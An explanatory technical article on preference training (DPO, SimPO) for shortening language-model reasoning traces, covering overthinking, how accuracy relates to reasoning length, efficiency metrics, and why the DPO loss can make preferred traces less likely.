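# Preference training for efficient reasoning in language models: reasoning length, accuracy and the likelihood of good reasoning

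## Reasoning traces, preference pairs and the training losses

Preference training for efficient reasoning fine-tunes a language model to reach correct answers with less written reasoning. Developers collect pairs of worked solutions to the same problem, mark the shorter correct one as preferred, and train the model to favour that kind of solution. The method takes much less compute than reinforcement learning, and in some experiments it halves the length of the reasoning with little drop in accuracy. A known fault is that the usual training losses depend only on the gap in likelihood between the two solutions, so a loss can fall while the preferred solution becomes less likely and accuracy drops. Most of the evidence comes from small open models, of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), working on mathematics.

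### Tokens, traces and overthinking

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws the next token from that distribution. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model R1 on problems with checkable answers. The traces lengthened steadily through training, although the reward did not depend on length.

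Longer reasoning traces often improve accuracy. Every frontier model now reasons, according to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a processor for language models, and several developers let the user set how much. One open model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, averages 67.1% on eight reasoning tests at an effort setting of 25. At a setting of 100, it averages 76.3% and writes about two and a half times as many tokens. Those extra tokens cost money. OpenAI, for instance, bills reasoning tokens as output.

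However, much of what a model writes in its trace doesn't help it reach the answer. In *Pruning Long Chain-of-Thought of Large Reasoning Models via Small-Scale Preference Optimization*, Hong, Liu and colleagues (2025) show a reasoning model using 5,465 tokens on an easy competition problem. After preference training, the trace for the same problem was 79% shorter, at about 1,130 tokens. They chose this example to illustrate their method, and the average reductions for their two models were smaller, at 52% and 58% across the 500 problems in the set it came from.

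Spending many more tokens on a problem than a correct solution needs is called overthinking. *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gave an early example. Asked for 2 plus 3, QwQ-32B-Preview wrote 901 tokens containing 13 separate solutions, including conversions to binary and Roman numerals. The first solution was correct and took 39 tokens. Across three sets of mathematics problems, when the models studied reached a correct answer, their first solution already gave it in more than 92% of cases.

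DeepSeek listed excessive reasoning on simple questions among R1's limitations, and the problem has persisted in later models. In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) cut traces from six open models at many points and had the model answer from each shortened trace. On average, 64.3% of the reasoning tokens came after accuracy first reached its maximum. Finding that point took 16 trial answers at every cut, each checked against the known solution, and no method could stop there without this information.

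Preference training tries to remove unnecessary reasoning by changing what the model tends to write. It uses preference pairs, each consisting of two traces for the same problem, one marked preferred (or chosen) and the other rejected. Hong and colleagues had their model answer each problem 16 times and kept only the problems it solved every time. For each of these, they marked the shortest trace as preferred and the longest as rejected. They used no human judgments or solutions from a stronger model.

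### The likelihood of a trace

The probability of a whole trace is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the problem and the tokens before it. Such products are too small to work with, so researchers use the log-likelihood, which is the sum of the log-probabilities the model assigns to the tokens. Every term is zero or negative, and a token with a probability of 82% contributes about −0.2.

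If every token has a log-likelihood of −0.2, a trace of 1,000 tokens has a total log-likelihood of −200, and a trace of 4,000 tokens has a total of −800. The longer trace is less likely by a factor of e⁶⁰⁰ only because it has more tokens. Dividing each total by the number of tokens gives the average log-likelihood, which is −0.2 for both traces.

The two measures can also rank traces in opposite orders. If the 1,000-token trace had less predictable wording and averaged −0.5 per token, its sum would be −500, still well above the other trace's −800, but its average would be lower. SimPO, a preference loss that needs no reference model, scores traces by the average, while most other preference losses use the sum.

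A model can assign a low log-likelihood to each individual long trace and still write long traces often, because there are so many possible ones that their small probabilities can add up to a large total.

Supervised fine-tuning puts likelihood to its plainest use. Developers take a set of example solutions and adjust the parameters so that the log-likelihood of each example rises. The loss, the number that training pushes down, is simply the average log-likelihood with its sign reversed:

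loss = −(1 / number of tokens) × log p(y)

where p(y) is the probability that the model gives to trace y. At each position in the example, the update raises the probability of the token that stands there. Probabilities sum to one, so the alternatives at that position lose as a group. To shorten a model's reasoning in this way, one would use its own shortest correct traces as the examples. The rejected traces have no role: supervised fine-tuning contains no information about what to avoid. (Some preference methods add the same quantity to their loss, to hold up the likelihood of the preferred trace; it then goes by the name of NLL term, for negative log-likelihood.)

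### From pairwise choice to the DPO loss

Preference losses use both traces, and most of them rest on a model of pairwise choice that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It works as well for sports teams as for pieces of text. Each competitor has a strength r, and the probability that A beats B depends on the difference:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal strengths give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same amount to both strengths doesn't change the probability, because it depends only on their difference. For traces, the strength is called the reward.

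In the older way of learning from preferences, developers first trained a separate network, the reward model, to predict people's choices. They then used reinforcement learning to push the language model towards answers with a high predicted reward, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to replace both stages with a single loss, now known as DPO.

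Their derivation begins with the goal of the second stage: make the average reward as large as possible, minus β times a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model. The reference model is normally a frozen copy of the model as it stood before preference training, and β is a positive number that the developer chooses. This problem has an exact solution. If p₀(y) is the probability of trace y under the reference model, the best attainable model gives it the probability

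p(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The solution reweights the reference model's probability for each trace according to that trace's reward. Dividing by Z makes the new probabilities sum to one. A large β keeps the model close to its reference. For example, a reward advantage of 0.2 multiplies the odds of one trace against another by about 7.4 when β is 0.1, but by about 1.5 when β is 0.5.

Nobody can compute Z, because it runs over every trace that the model could possibly write. The way round this is to turn the formula inside out and solve it for the reward:

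r(y) = β × log(p(y) / p₀(y)) + β × log Z

The reward of a trace is now a log-ratio, which records how much likelier the trace has become relative to the reference model, plus a term that is identical for every trace to the same problem. Since the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, that shared term cancels. What remains contains nothing but quantities that a computer can read off the two models. Writing y⁺ for the preferred trace and y⁻ for the rejected one, the DPO loss is

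loss = −log σ( β × log(p(y⁺)/p₀(y⁺)) − β × log(p(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻)) )

The expression inside σ is the margin, the score of the preferred trace minus the score of the rejected one.

In the earlier example, the preferred trace has a log-likelihood of −200 under the reference model and the rejected trace has −800. Training starts from the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero, the margin is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training moves the two log-likelihoods to −190 and −830, the log-ratios become +10 and −30. With β at 0.1, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, the scores are +1 and −3, the margin is 4 and the loss falls to 0.02. The short trace was much more likely from the start, but this did not lower the loss, which depends only on changes from the reference. With β at 0.5, the log-likelihoods would have had to move apart by only 8, instead of 40, for the same margin. A larger β therefore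 keeps the model closer to the reference, because a smaller change is enough to bring the loss down.

Each update pushes up the log-likelihood of the preferred trace and pushes down that of the rejected one, with a weight that grows as the current scores favour the rejected trace more. The weight is 0.5 at the start of the example and about 0.02 once the margin reaches 4, so a pair has little effect on training once the model orders it correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found the weighting important because the model could degenerate without it. In their summarisation examples, the unweighted version produced strings of the word "when".

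The Bradley-Terry model assumes noisy choices, in which the weaker option occasionally wins. This fits length preferences awkwardly, because a rule that always prefers the shorter correct trace has no noise. No finite margin then minimizes the loss, since widening the margin always lowers it a little further. In practice, the shrinking gradient weight, the learning rate and the number of steps determine where the model ends up.

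Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO with models of up to 6 billion parameters on film-review sentiment, summaries of forum posts and single-turn dialogue. These texts are far shorter than reasoning traces of several thousand tokens. Hong and colleagues compared DPO with supervised fine-tuning on the preferred traces alone, which gives some idea of what the rejected traces contribute in reasoning. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with each method, using about 400 pairs. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, supervised fine-tuning cut the average length by 10% and accuracy fell from 92.2% to 91.0%. DPO cut the length by 33%, with accuracy at 92.0%. On easier school problems, supervised fine-tuning cut the length more than DPO did (52% against 37%), but it lost 2.4 points of accuracy while DPO gained one point. The methods used different learning rates and the comparison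 stops after 50 training steps, so the exact ranking is less reliable than the general pattern.

The leading laboratories no longer put most of their effort into DPO. In *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training (the training that follows a model's initial pass over large amounts of text), Lambert notes that the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 used DPO on reasoning traces in 2025. Lambert thinks DPO can produce a good model but not the best one. The recipe in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) has no DPO stage. It starts with supervised fine-tuning, followed by reinforcement learning and distillation, in which a model learns from another model's outputs.

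### Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

Reinforcement learning with checkable answers needs no preference pairs. To train R1-Zero, the variant of R1 that skipped supervised fine-tuning, DeepSeek had the model write 16 answers to each problem. A program scored each answer by comparing its final result with the known one or by running its code against test cases. The algorithm, GRPO, compared each score with those of the other answers to the same problem, then made high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The updated model then wrote new answers, and the cycle repeated. Accuracy on a hard competition exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DPO, by contrast, normally uses a fixed set of pairs made before training, and nothing in its loss checks what the model writes as it changes. Its advantage is that it needs less compute. Hong and colleagues estimate that their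 own preference training took about 10 GPU-hours for the 7-billion-parameter model, including sampling, compared with 560 to 5,760 for three reinforcement-learning methods with similar aims, though they offer these figures only as orders of magnitude.

### The benchmarks

Four sets of problems recur in the experiments:

- GSM8K has 1,319 word problems in grade-school arithmetic.
- MATH-500 has 500 problems from high-school competitions, graded from level 1 to level 5.
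- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, supplies 30 much harder problems a year, each with a number as its answer.
- GPQA has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists. Most researchers use its cleanest 198, known as GPQA-Diamond.

Hong and colleagues ran all four on two small reasoning models from DeepSeek, before any shortening:

| Benchmark | Value of one problem | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
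|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.08 points | 86.3%, 2,457 tokens | 91.8%, 1,677 tokens |
| MATH-500 | 0.2 points | 83.0%, 5,665 tokens | 92.2%, 4,223 tokens |
| AIME 2024 | 3.3 points | 29.2%, 16,355 tokens | 51.5%, 13,411 tokens |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.5 points | 34.9%, 10,312 tokens | 49.0%, 9,237 tokens |

Small differences in AIME scores need careful interpretation because the exam has few problems. The larger model's score on AIME 2024 fell from 51.5% to 48.8% after training for shorter traces, a drop equivalent to less than one problem. Hong and colleagues averaged scores over 16 sampled answers per problem, which removes much of the luck in any one attempt but doesn't add problems to the exam. Guan and colleagues pool three years of AIME, so each problem is worth about 1.1 percentage points.

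Most of these tests are too easy for the leading models of 2026. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solves 93.0% of GSM8K before any post-training, and R1 had already reached 97.3% on MATH-500 in January 2025. *AIME* (2026), a results page from the model-testing company Vals AI, lists a top score of 98.13% in April 2026. The company has since stopped running the exam on new models. Small models still have room to improve on AIME and GPQA-Diamond. Guan and colleagues used both, along with MATH-500, in October 2026 to measure overthinking in models of 4 to 32 billion parameters.

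## How accuracy depends on the length of reasoning

Training a model to prefer shorter traces only makes sense if the extra length wasn't producing more correct answers. Research on this question often conflates three claims, though evidence for one isn't necessarily evidence for the others. The first is that longer traces are more often wrong, which is a correlation. The second is that making a model write more or less changes its accuracy, which is a causal claim. The third is that each problem has a length at which the model is most likely to solve it.

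### Longer traces are more often wrong

Hong and colleagues tested the correlation between reasoning length and accuracy on LIMR, a set of mathematics problems, using DeepSeek models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They sampled 16 traces per problem, ranked them from shortest to longest, and computed the accuracy at each rank across the whole set. Accuracy was stable among the shorter traces but began to fall at about rank 10 for the larger model and rank 7 for the smaller one. Accuracy exceeded 90% at about 2,200 tokens, on problems where the average trace was 7,000 tokens long.

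Hong and colleagues call this a correlation and don't conclude that the extra length causes the errors. On a harder problem, a model tries more approaches and checks its work more often, so difficulty produces both the length and the errors. Comparisons between problems fit this account. In *OckBench* (2025), a benchmark of reasoning efficiency, OpenAI's reasoning models generally used more tokens on problems with lower pass rates. In *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026), the median failed attempt by a much larger model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, used four to six times as many reasoning tokens as its median successful one.

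However, differences between problems can't explain the decline that Hong and colleagues found, because every rank in their test contains one trace from each problem. Problems that the model always or never solves contribute equally to all 16 ranks, so the decline must come from problems that it solves only some of the time. Difficulty could still be responsible, but only through differences between attempts at the same problem. An attempt that goes wrong early may lead to more backtracking and end up both long and wrong, and cutting it short wouldn't make it correct.

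Other experiments have found the same pattern among traces for the same problem. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) compared the shortest, the longest and a random trace for each question. On mathematics, choosing the shortest raised average accuracy by 2.2 to 15.7 percentage points over the random choice, depending on the model. Choosing the longest lowered it by 5.4 to 18.8 points across all the benchmarks. The comparison left out traces that hit the length limit before finishing, so truncation doesn't explain the gap.

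Very short traces can also be less accurate. In *To Think or Not to Think*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared the length of each trace with the average length of the correct traces for the same question, using three of Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. On questions that a model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, accuracy peaked at or slightly below that average and fell on both sides. Accuracy varied little with length on other questions, staying high on easier ones and low on harder ones. The method makes a peak near the average somewhat more likely, because it measures every length relative to the average for correct traces.

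Length isn't a reliable sign of difficulty either. In *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 101,700 tokens on failed attempts at the easiest problems and 73,900 on failed attempts at the hardest. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed similar drops. The simplest interpretation offered in the paper is that these models abandon each line of reasoning sooner when a problem is very hard.

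### Forcing a fixed model to write more or less

To test for a causal effect, researchers have to change the length themselves. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, did this without retraining the models. Whenever a model was about to end its reasoning, they replaced the end marker with "Wait" so that it would continue. They repeated this several times on GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME 2024, with three DeepSeek models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

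Accuracy rose at first and then fell as reasoning got longer. On GSM8K, the smallest model scored 82.2% with an average of 385 thinking tokens, 87.3% with 1,100 and 70.3% with 15,980. On MATH-500, the early gain was only 1.5 points, and accuracy later fell from its normal 83.2% to 78.3%.

Ghosal and colleagues explain the rise and fall by the spread of the model's answers. They sampled several final answers after each "Wait" and found that these became more varied. Their simplified model places answers on a line, with the model's answers spread around one point and the reward around another. If d is the distance between the two centres, s the spread of the answers and w the width of the reward, then

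expected reward ∝ (1/√v) × exp(−d² / 2v), with v = s² + w²

The likelihood of a correct answer is largest when the variance of the answers, v, equals d², where d is the distance between the typical answer and the correct one. When the typical answer is wrong, a little more spread helps because some answers are correct by chance, but too much spread makes this less likely. When the typical answer is already correct, d is zero and any extra spread reduces accuracy. On this account, the early gains from longer reasoning come from chance rather than better reasoning. The account is very simplified, since a wrong answer to a mathematics problem gets no credit for being close.

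The experiment shows that lengthening a trace by repeatedly inserting "Wait" eventually reduces accuracy. It doesn't isolate the effect of length, because "Wait" also prompts the model to reconsider an answer that may have been right. Ghosal and colleagues got higher accuracy from the same number of tokens by generating several independent traces and taking the most common answer. With about 16,000 tokens per problem on GSM8K, this raised the smallest model's accuracy by 10.1 points over normal reasoning, while repeated "Wait" insertions lowered it by nearly 12 points.

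The effect of shortening also depends heavily on how it is done. *SmartThinker* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of shortening the reasoning of the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, averaging results over three sets of mathematics problems. The unaltered model scored 60.7% with 9,980 tokens. Cutting its reasoning off at 8,000 tokens reduced the average length to 5,658 tokens and accuracy to 46.7%. Reinforcement learning with a reward for brevity reduced the average length to 5,169 tokens, but accuracy was 61.9%, about 15 points higher than with the cutoff. Training can teach a model to leave out the parts of its reasoning it doesn't need, while truncation removes the end.

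Accuracy and length are related more regularly when prompts are used to vary the length. *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B with many prompts for shorter reasoning, including instructions to use bullet points, only numbers or Chinese. Almost all the prompts fell on a single curve of accuracy against length, regardless of style. Results departed from the curve more often for weaker models on harder problems. These three models normally write much less than reasoning models, so the curve may cover only the range where extra reasoning still helps.

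### Training models to different lengths

Preference training changes the model itself, so a closer test is to train many versions of one model to write at different lengths. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) did this with reinforcement learning in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*. They trained DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter model with three methods of length control at various strengths, and also trained versions with no length penalty. They used one of the three methods on two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They tested all three models on four sets of mathematics problems, and also tested the DeepSeek model on two sets of coding problems.

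In most of these settings, accuracy was highest at an intermediate length and then levelled off or fell. The clearest case was the 4-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024. It scored 24.7% at about 6,600 tokens with a length penalty, but 19.5% at more than 12,000 tokens without one. That is a difference of only about one and a half problems.

There were exceptions. On AIME 2025, the hardest of the four mathematics sets, accuracy kept rising over the whole range of lengths for both Qwen3 models, from 27.4% to 35.6% for one and from 13.3% to 21.5% for the other. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the version without a penalty did as well as the best penalised version or slightly better. Nohara and colleagues suggest that even the models that wrote the most had not reached the length at which accuracy starts to fall on AIME 2025.

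They also tested two simpler explanations on the DeepSeek model. To check whether the decline at long lengths came from answers running past the 32,000-token limit, they doubled the limit, and the decline remained. To check whether the low accuracy at short lengths came from training on fewer tokens, they gave every version the same training time, and accuracy at those lengths was still low.

The most useful part of the study is its explanation for the decline. Nohara and colleagues sampled many answers to each problem and separated three quantities:

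- Sample accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct.
- Mode accuracy is the share of problems for which the most common answer is correct.
- Mode leakage is the average share of answers that differ from the most common one.

Suppose a short-writing and a long-writing version of a model each answer three problems ten times:

| | Short-writing version | Long-writing version |
|---|---|---|
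| Problem A | 9 correct, 1 wrong | 7 correct, 3 different wrong answers |
| Problem B | 9 correct, 1 wrong | 7 correct, 3 different wrong answers |
| Problem C | 3 correct, 5 with the same wrong answer, 2 with other wrong answers | 5 correct, 5 different wrong answers |
| Sample accuracy | 21 of 30 (70%) | 19 of 30 (63%) |
| Mode accuracy | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mode leakage | 7 of 30 (23%) | 11 of 30 (37%) |

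The version that writes longer reasoning is less accurate if each problem gets a single answer, but more accurate if the user samples ten answers and takes the most common, because its errors are scattered and its correct answers agree. Nohara and colleagues found this pattern in most of their settings. As average length grew, mode accuracy (the accuracy of the most common answer) kept rising even where sample accuracy (the accuracy of individual answers) had stalled or fallen. Mode leakage also rose at long lengths.

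This changes the explanation that Ghosal and colleagues gave. In their simplified model, the centre of the answers stays fixed while the spread grows, but in the trained models the centre also improved. Longer reasoning therefore made the answers better in one respect, though the growing spread eventually outweighed that improvement. A developer who tests a model with shortened reasoning on single answers could therefore report no loss, even though the model has become worse for anyone who samples several answers and takes a vote.

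These results show the effect of varying the strength of a length penalty. Because the penalty also changes which kinds of reasoning the training reinforces, they don't quite isolate the effect of length. He and colleagues rewarded length directly and found that late in training the additional tokens tended to come with more repetition. All of these models learned through reinforcement learning, and training on preference pairs could produce a different relationship between length and accuracy.

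### Why each problem might have a best length

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, offer a theory of the inverted U, in which accuracy first rises with length and then falls. They imagine a long sum with T additions, which a model works through in N steps. With few steps, each one contains many additions and is easy to get wrong. With many steps, each one is simple but there are more chances to slip, for instance by copying the remaining numbers incorrectly. Leaving out a constant factor, their formula is

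accuracy = [(1 − T/C) × (1 − T/(N × M))]ᴺ

The first bracket is the chance of setting up a step correctly, where C is the longest sum the model has learned to handle. The second is the chance of carrying it out correctly, where M measures how much the model can do at once. Every step must succeed, so the product is raised to the power N.

For a sum with 10 additions, with C at 500 and M at 20, doing everything in one step gives an accuracy of 49%. Three steps give the highest accuracy, 54%, while ten steps give 49% and 20 steps give 40%. If the sum has 20 additions, the best number of steps rises to four. If the model is twice as capable (M = 40), one or two steps are enough for the original sum, and accuracy is about 74%. The theory thus predicts that the best length grows with difficulty and shrinks with capability.

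Wu and colleagues found both trends in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, using the hardest level of problems in MATH, the dataset from which MATH-500 is drawn. They generated 60 solutions of varied length for each question. The best length fell from 14 steps for the 1.5-billion-parameter model to 4 for the 72-billion-parameter model. For the smallest model, the best length tended to be longer on harder questions, with a correlation of 0.57. The comparison between models used only 30 questions per model, and with 60 solutions spread over many lengths, which length scores best depends partly on chance.

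A larger problem is that the formula treats every mistake as final. Reasoning models often go back and correct their mistakes, and much of the length of their traces comes from this checking. Wu and colleagues treat the checking as just another way of dividing up a problem. They also used Qwen2.5 instruction-following models rather than reasoning models, so their step counts are weak evidence about traces of several thousand tokens.

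The trends also don't distinguish this theory from others. *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025) predicts the same two trends from a different mechanism, a balance between underfitting and overfitting during training. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) also predicts that the best length shrinks as models become more capable. On AIME, however, it found no single best length across the problems. Accuracy had no clear peak on the hardest group, though longer reasoning could still reduce it.

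A single problem may have no best reasoning length. Hu and colleagues showed that, if the lengths of all traces and of the correct ones follow bell curves, accuracy peaks at a finite length only when the correct traces vary less in length than the traces overall. Otherwise, the estimated accuracy keeps rising toward ever longer or ever shorter reasoning. A peak marks the length at which the model's own traces were most often right, but this is again a correlation, and pushing other traces to that length may not make them correct. Several training methods nevertheless use such estimates to set a different target length for each problem.

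### Measuring the trade-off

Researchers say that one model dominates another when it is more accurate and its reasoning is shorter. The Pareto front is the set of models that no other model dominates, usually drawn on a chart of accuracy against tokens. But the front doesn't rank the models on it. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) compared about ten ways of training Qwen3-8B. On six of its seven test sets, one of the baselines neither dominated the other methods nor was dominated by them.

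To get a single ranking, some researchers divide accuracy by length. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2026) divide the total number of correct answers by the total number of tokens, in thousands. They don't average the ratios for individual problems, because a few short lucky guesses would dominate the average. On a test of logical deduction, GPT-5 was more accurate than o3, an earlier OpenAI model (92% against 89%), but used more tokens, so it had about 0.13 correct answers per 1,000 tokens against 0.15. This ratio can favour poor models. A model that scores 30% with 500 tokens per problem gets 0.6, four times o3's figure. Kaiser and colleagues therefore break the ratio into the share of answers that finish within the token limit, the accuracy of those answers, and the average length.

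Another score is overthinking-adjusted accuracy, which Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *OptimalThinkingBench*, define as the share of problems that a model answers correctly in fewer than t tokens. The choice of t matters a great deal. A small value gives most reasoning models a score near zero, and a large one doesn't penalise overthinking. Aggarwal and colleagues therefore average the score over all values of t up to a maximum. This works out to a simple rule for each problem:

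score = 1 − (tokens used / maximum), if the answer is correct and within the maximum; otherwise 0

With a maximum of 8,000 tokens, a correct answer earns 0.75 if it takes 2,000 tokens and nothing if it takes 9,000, the same as a wrong answer. Aggarwal and colleagues set the maximum at 1,000 tokens for a test of simple questions. Qwen3-8B answered 98.1% of them correctly but averaged 1,588 thinking tokens, so it scored only 16.3 out of 100. With reasoning switched off, it scored 95.8. The score of 16.3 is fair for questions such as converting a metre to centimetres. But on a second test, of hard problems, the same model's accuracy, ignoring length, was 47.7% with reasoning and 14.0% without, so Aggarwal and colleagues combine the two tests into one figure.

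*Correct, Concise and Complete* also applies the score to harder tests, with the maximum length set to the original model's average on each test. Correct answers longer than that score zero, probably including answers to many of the hardest problems the model can solve. The score can also fall when accuracy and length both improve. After training, DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model was slightly more accurate (50.7% against 50.3%) and its responses were 26% shorter, yet its score fell from 62.1 to 59.7. Both scores are higher than the accuracies, which isn't possible under the published formula, so they must include some further scaling and are hard to interpret.

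Combined scores also depend on a judgement about how much accuracy is worth giving up. Hu and colleagues report the AE score, in which a positive value counts as an improvement. One method they tested scores 0.26 because it cut the 7-billion-parameter model's average length by 59%, even though accuracy fell from 73.1% to 68.3%. Someone who needs correct answers may not accept that loss of accuracy for shorter reasoning.

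Average length can mislead, depending on which answers it includes. One reason to count only correct answers is that, as *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) points out, it is unclear what efficiency means for a trace that never reaches the right answer. But averaging over only correct answers penalises a model for solving harder problems. Suppose a test has eight easy problems and two hard ones. Models A and B both solve the easy ones in 1,000 tokens each. A fails the hard ones after 10,000 tokens each, while B solves them in 6,000 each. Averaged over correct answers only, A takes 1,000 tokens and B takes 2,000, so A looks twice as efficient, even though B solves more problems and never uses more tokens than A on any of them. Over all ten answers, A averages 2,800 tokens and B averages 2,000.

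Average length over all answers can be misleading, because a model can lower it by making its wrong answers shorter. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) trained models to prefer shorter answers, and most of the reduction came from incorrect responses, which had been much longer than correct ones before training. Shorter failures save money, but they are little evidence that successful reasoning became more concise. A fairer comparison measures length on the problems that both models solve, and reports accuracy and the length of failed attempts separately.

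## How preference training can make good reasoning less likely

Training with DPO and similar losses often makes the short correct traces it is meant to promote less likely, even as the loss falls. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It has occurred if the loss and the average log-likelihood of the preferred responses in the training set are both lower after training than before. The same test works for a single preference pair.

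The definition covers both harmless and harmful falls in the preferred response's probability. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that become more likely are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. Their experiments use short responses to opinion statements and unsafe requests, so claims about reasoning traces of several thousand tokens need separate evidence.

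### Why the loss allows both traces to fall

The DPO loss depends only on the margin, and many different outcomes produce the same margin. In the earlier example, the preferred trace started with a log-likelihood of −200 and the rejected trace with −800. With β at 0.1, each of these outcomes gives a margin of 4 and a loss of 0.02:

| Outcome | Preferred trace | Rejected trace | Log-ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
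| Preferred rises, rejected falls | −190 | −830 | +10 and −30 |
| Both fall | −210 | −850 | −10 and −50 |
| Both rise | −150 | −790 | +50 and +10 |

In the second row, training has made the preferred trace about 22,000 times (e¹⁰) less likely. The loss and the weight on further updates are the same as in the first row because both depend only on the margin, so nothing in the loss moves the model from the second outcome back to the first. As *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) points out, two models can improve on the same preference objective while redistributing probability in very different ways.

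All three rows are possible in practice. Lin and Han (2026), in *Surgical Post-Training*, trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 4,000 mathematics pairs. Each pair contained one of the model's wrong solutions and a version that Gemini 2.5 Pro had corrected with as few edits as possible. Late in DPO training, the score of the corrected solutions stopped growing while the score of the wrong ones dropped sharply. In *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025), the preferred programs became less likely, even when supervised fine-tuning had first made them more likely.

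### When an update lowers the preferred trace

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, worked out when a single update has this effect, and they call the cause gradient entanglement. The gradient of a trace's log-likelihood gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the log-likelihood changes as that parameter changes. A DPO update moves the parameters by C × (g⁺ − g⁻), where g⁺ and g⁻ are the gradients for the preferred and rejected traces, and C is a small positive number that combines the learning rate, β and the weight of the pair.

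To find the effect on either trace, take the inner product of this movement with the trace's own gradient. The inner product g⁺·g⁻ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. It is large and positive when a change that makes one trace likelier also makes the other likelier. For a small step,

change in log p(y⁺) ≈ C × (|g⁺|² − g⁺·g⁻)

change in log p(y⁻) ≈ C × (g⁺·g⁻ − |g⁻|²)

The first term in the top line is the increase in the preferred trace's log-likelihood from its own gradient. The second is the decrease caused by pushing the rejected trace down. If the decrease is larger, the preferred trace becomes less likely. Subtracting the second line from the first gives the change in the gap between the two log-likelihoods, C × |g⁺ − g⁻|², which is never negative. Every small step therefore widens the gap or leaves it unchanged, even when the preferred trace becomes less likely.

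Suppose |g⁺|² is 4, |g⁻|² is 9 and the inner product is 5. In units of C, the preferred trace changes by 4 − 5 = −1 and the rejected trace by 5 − 9 = −4. Both have become less likely, but the gap has grown by 3. Other values give the other two outcomes:

| Squared size of preferred gradient | Squared size of rejected gradient | Inner product | Preferred trace | Rejected trace | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
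| 4 | 9 | 1 | +3 | −8 | +11 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | +4 | +1 | +3 |

The inner product of the two gradients can't exceed the product of their sizes, so it can exceed |g⁺|² only if the rejected gradient is larger than the preferred one. The preferred trace therefore becomes less likely when the gradients point in similar directions and the rejected gradient is sufficiently larger.

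Both conditions are common. When Yuan and colleagues used DPO to train the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on summaries of forum posts, the log-likelihoods of both the chosen and rejected summaries fell. They report that the rejected gradient was often larger than the chosen one. Oh, Choi and colleagues (2025) found in *Future Policy Aware Preference Learning for Mathematical Reasoning* that the rejected gradient was consistently larger on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to MATH problems. The imbalance can also grow during training. The gradient of a token's log-likelihood tends to be larger when the token is less likely, so making the rejected trace less likely can increase its effect on later updates.

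Pairs in which the shorter trace is preferred probably make the imbalance worse. This is an inference from how log-likelihoods add up, not a measured result. The gradient of a whole trace is the sum of its tokens' gradients. If the rejected trace has four times as many tokens as the preferred one, with gradients of similar size, its total gradient will be about twice as large when the token gradients point in unrelated directions and four times as large when they all point the same way. There will be exceptions, because a long trace may consist mostly of predictable tokens, which have small gradients.

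SimPO reduces the imbalance because averaging over tokens scales down the gradient of a long trace. In the worked case, if the rejected trace is 1.5 times as long as the preferred one, its downward effect on the preferred trace shrinks from 5 to 3.3, and the preferred trace rises by 0.7 instead of falling by 1. Yuan and colleagues conclude that when the two lengths differ greatly, SimPO is more likely than DPO to raise the preferred trace and lower the rejected one. In their experiment, though, both averages still fell under SimPO.

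The formulas describe one small step on one pair. In real training, updates on other pairs also change the likelihood of the preferred trace, and Razin and colleagues show that these updates can lower it even when the other pairs' preferences are unrelated to that trace.

### Why reasoning traces are exposed

The gradients for two traces point in similar directions when the traces have a lot in common. If the traces differ only in their final token, the gradients at that token point in opposite directions and the preferred token becomes more likely. The preferred trace can become less likely because of tokens that both traces contain after they diverge.

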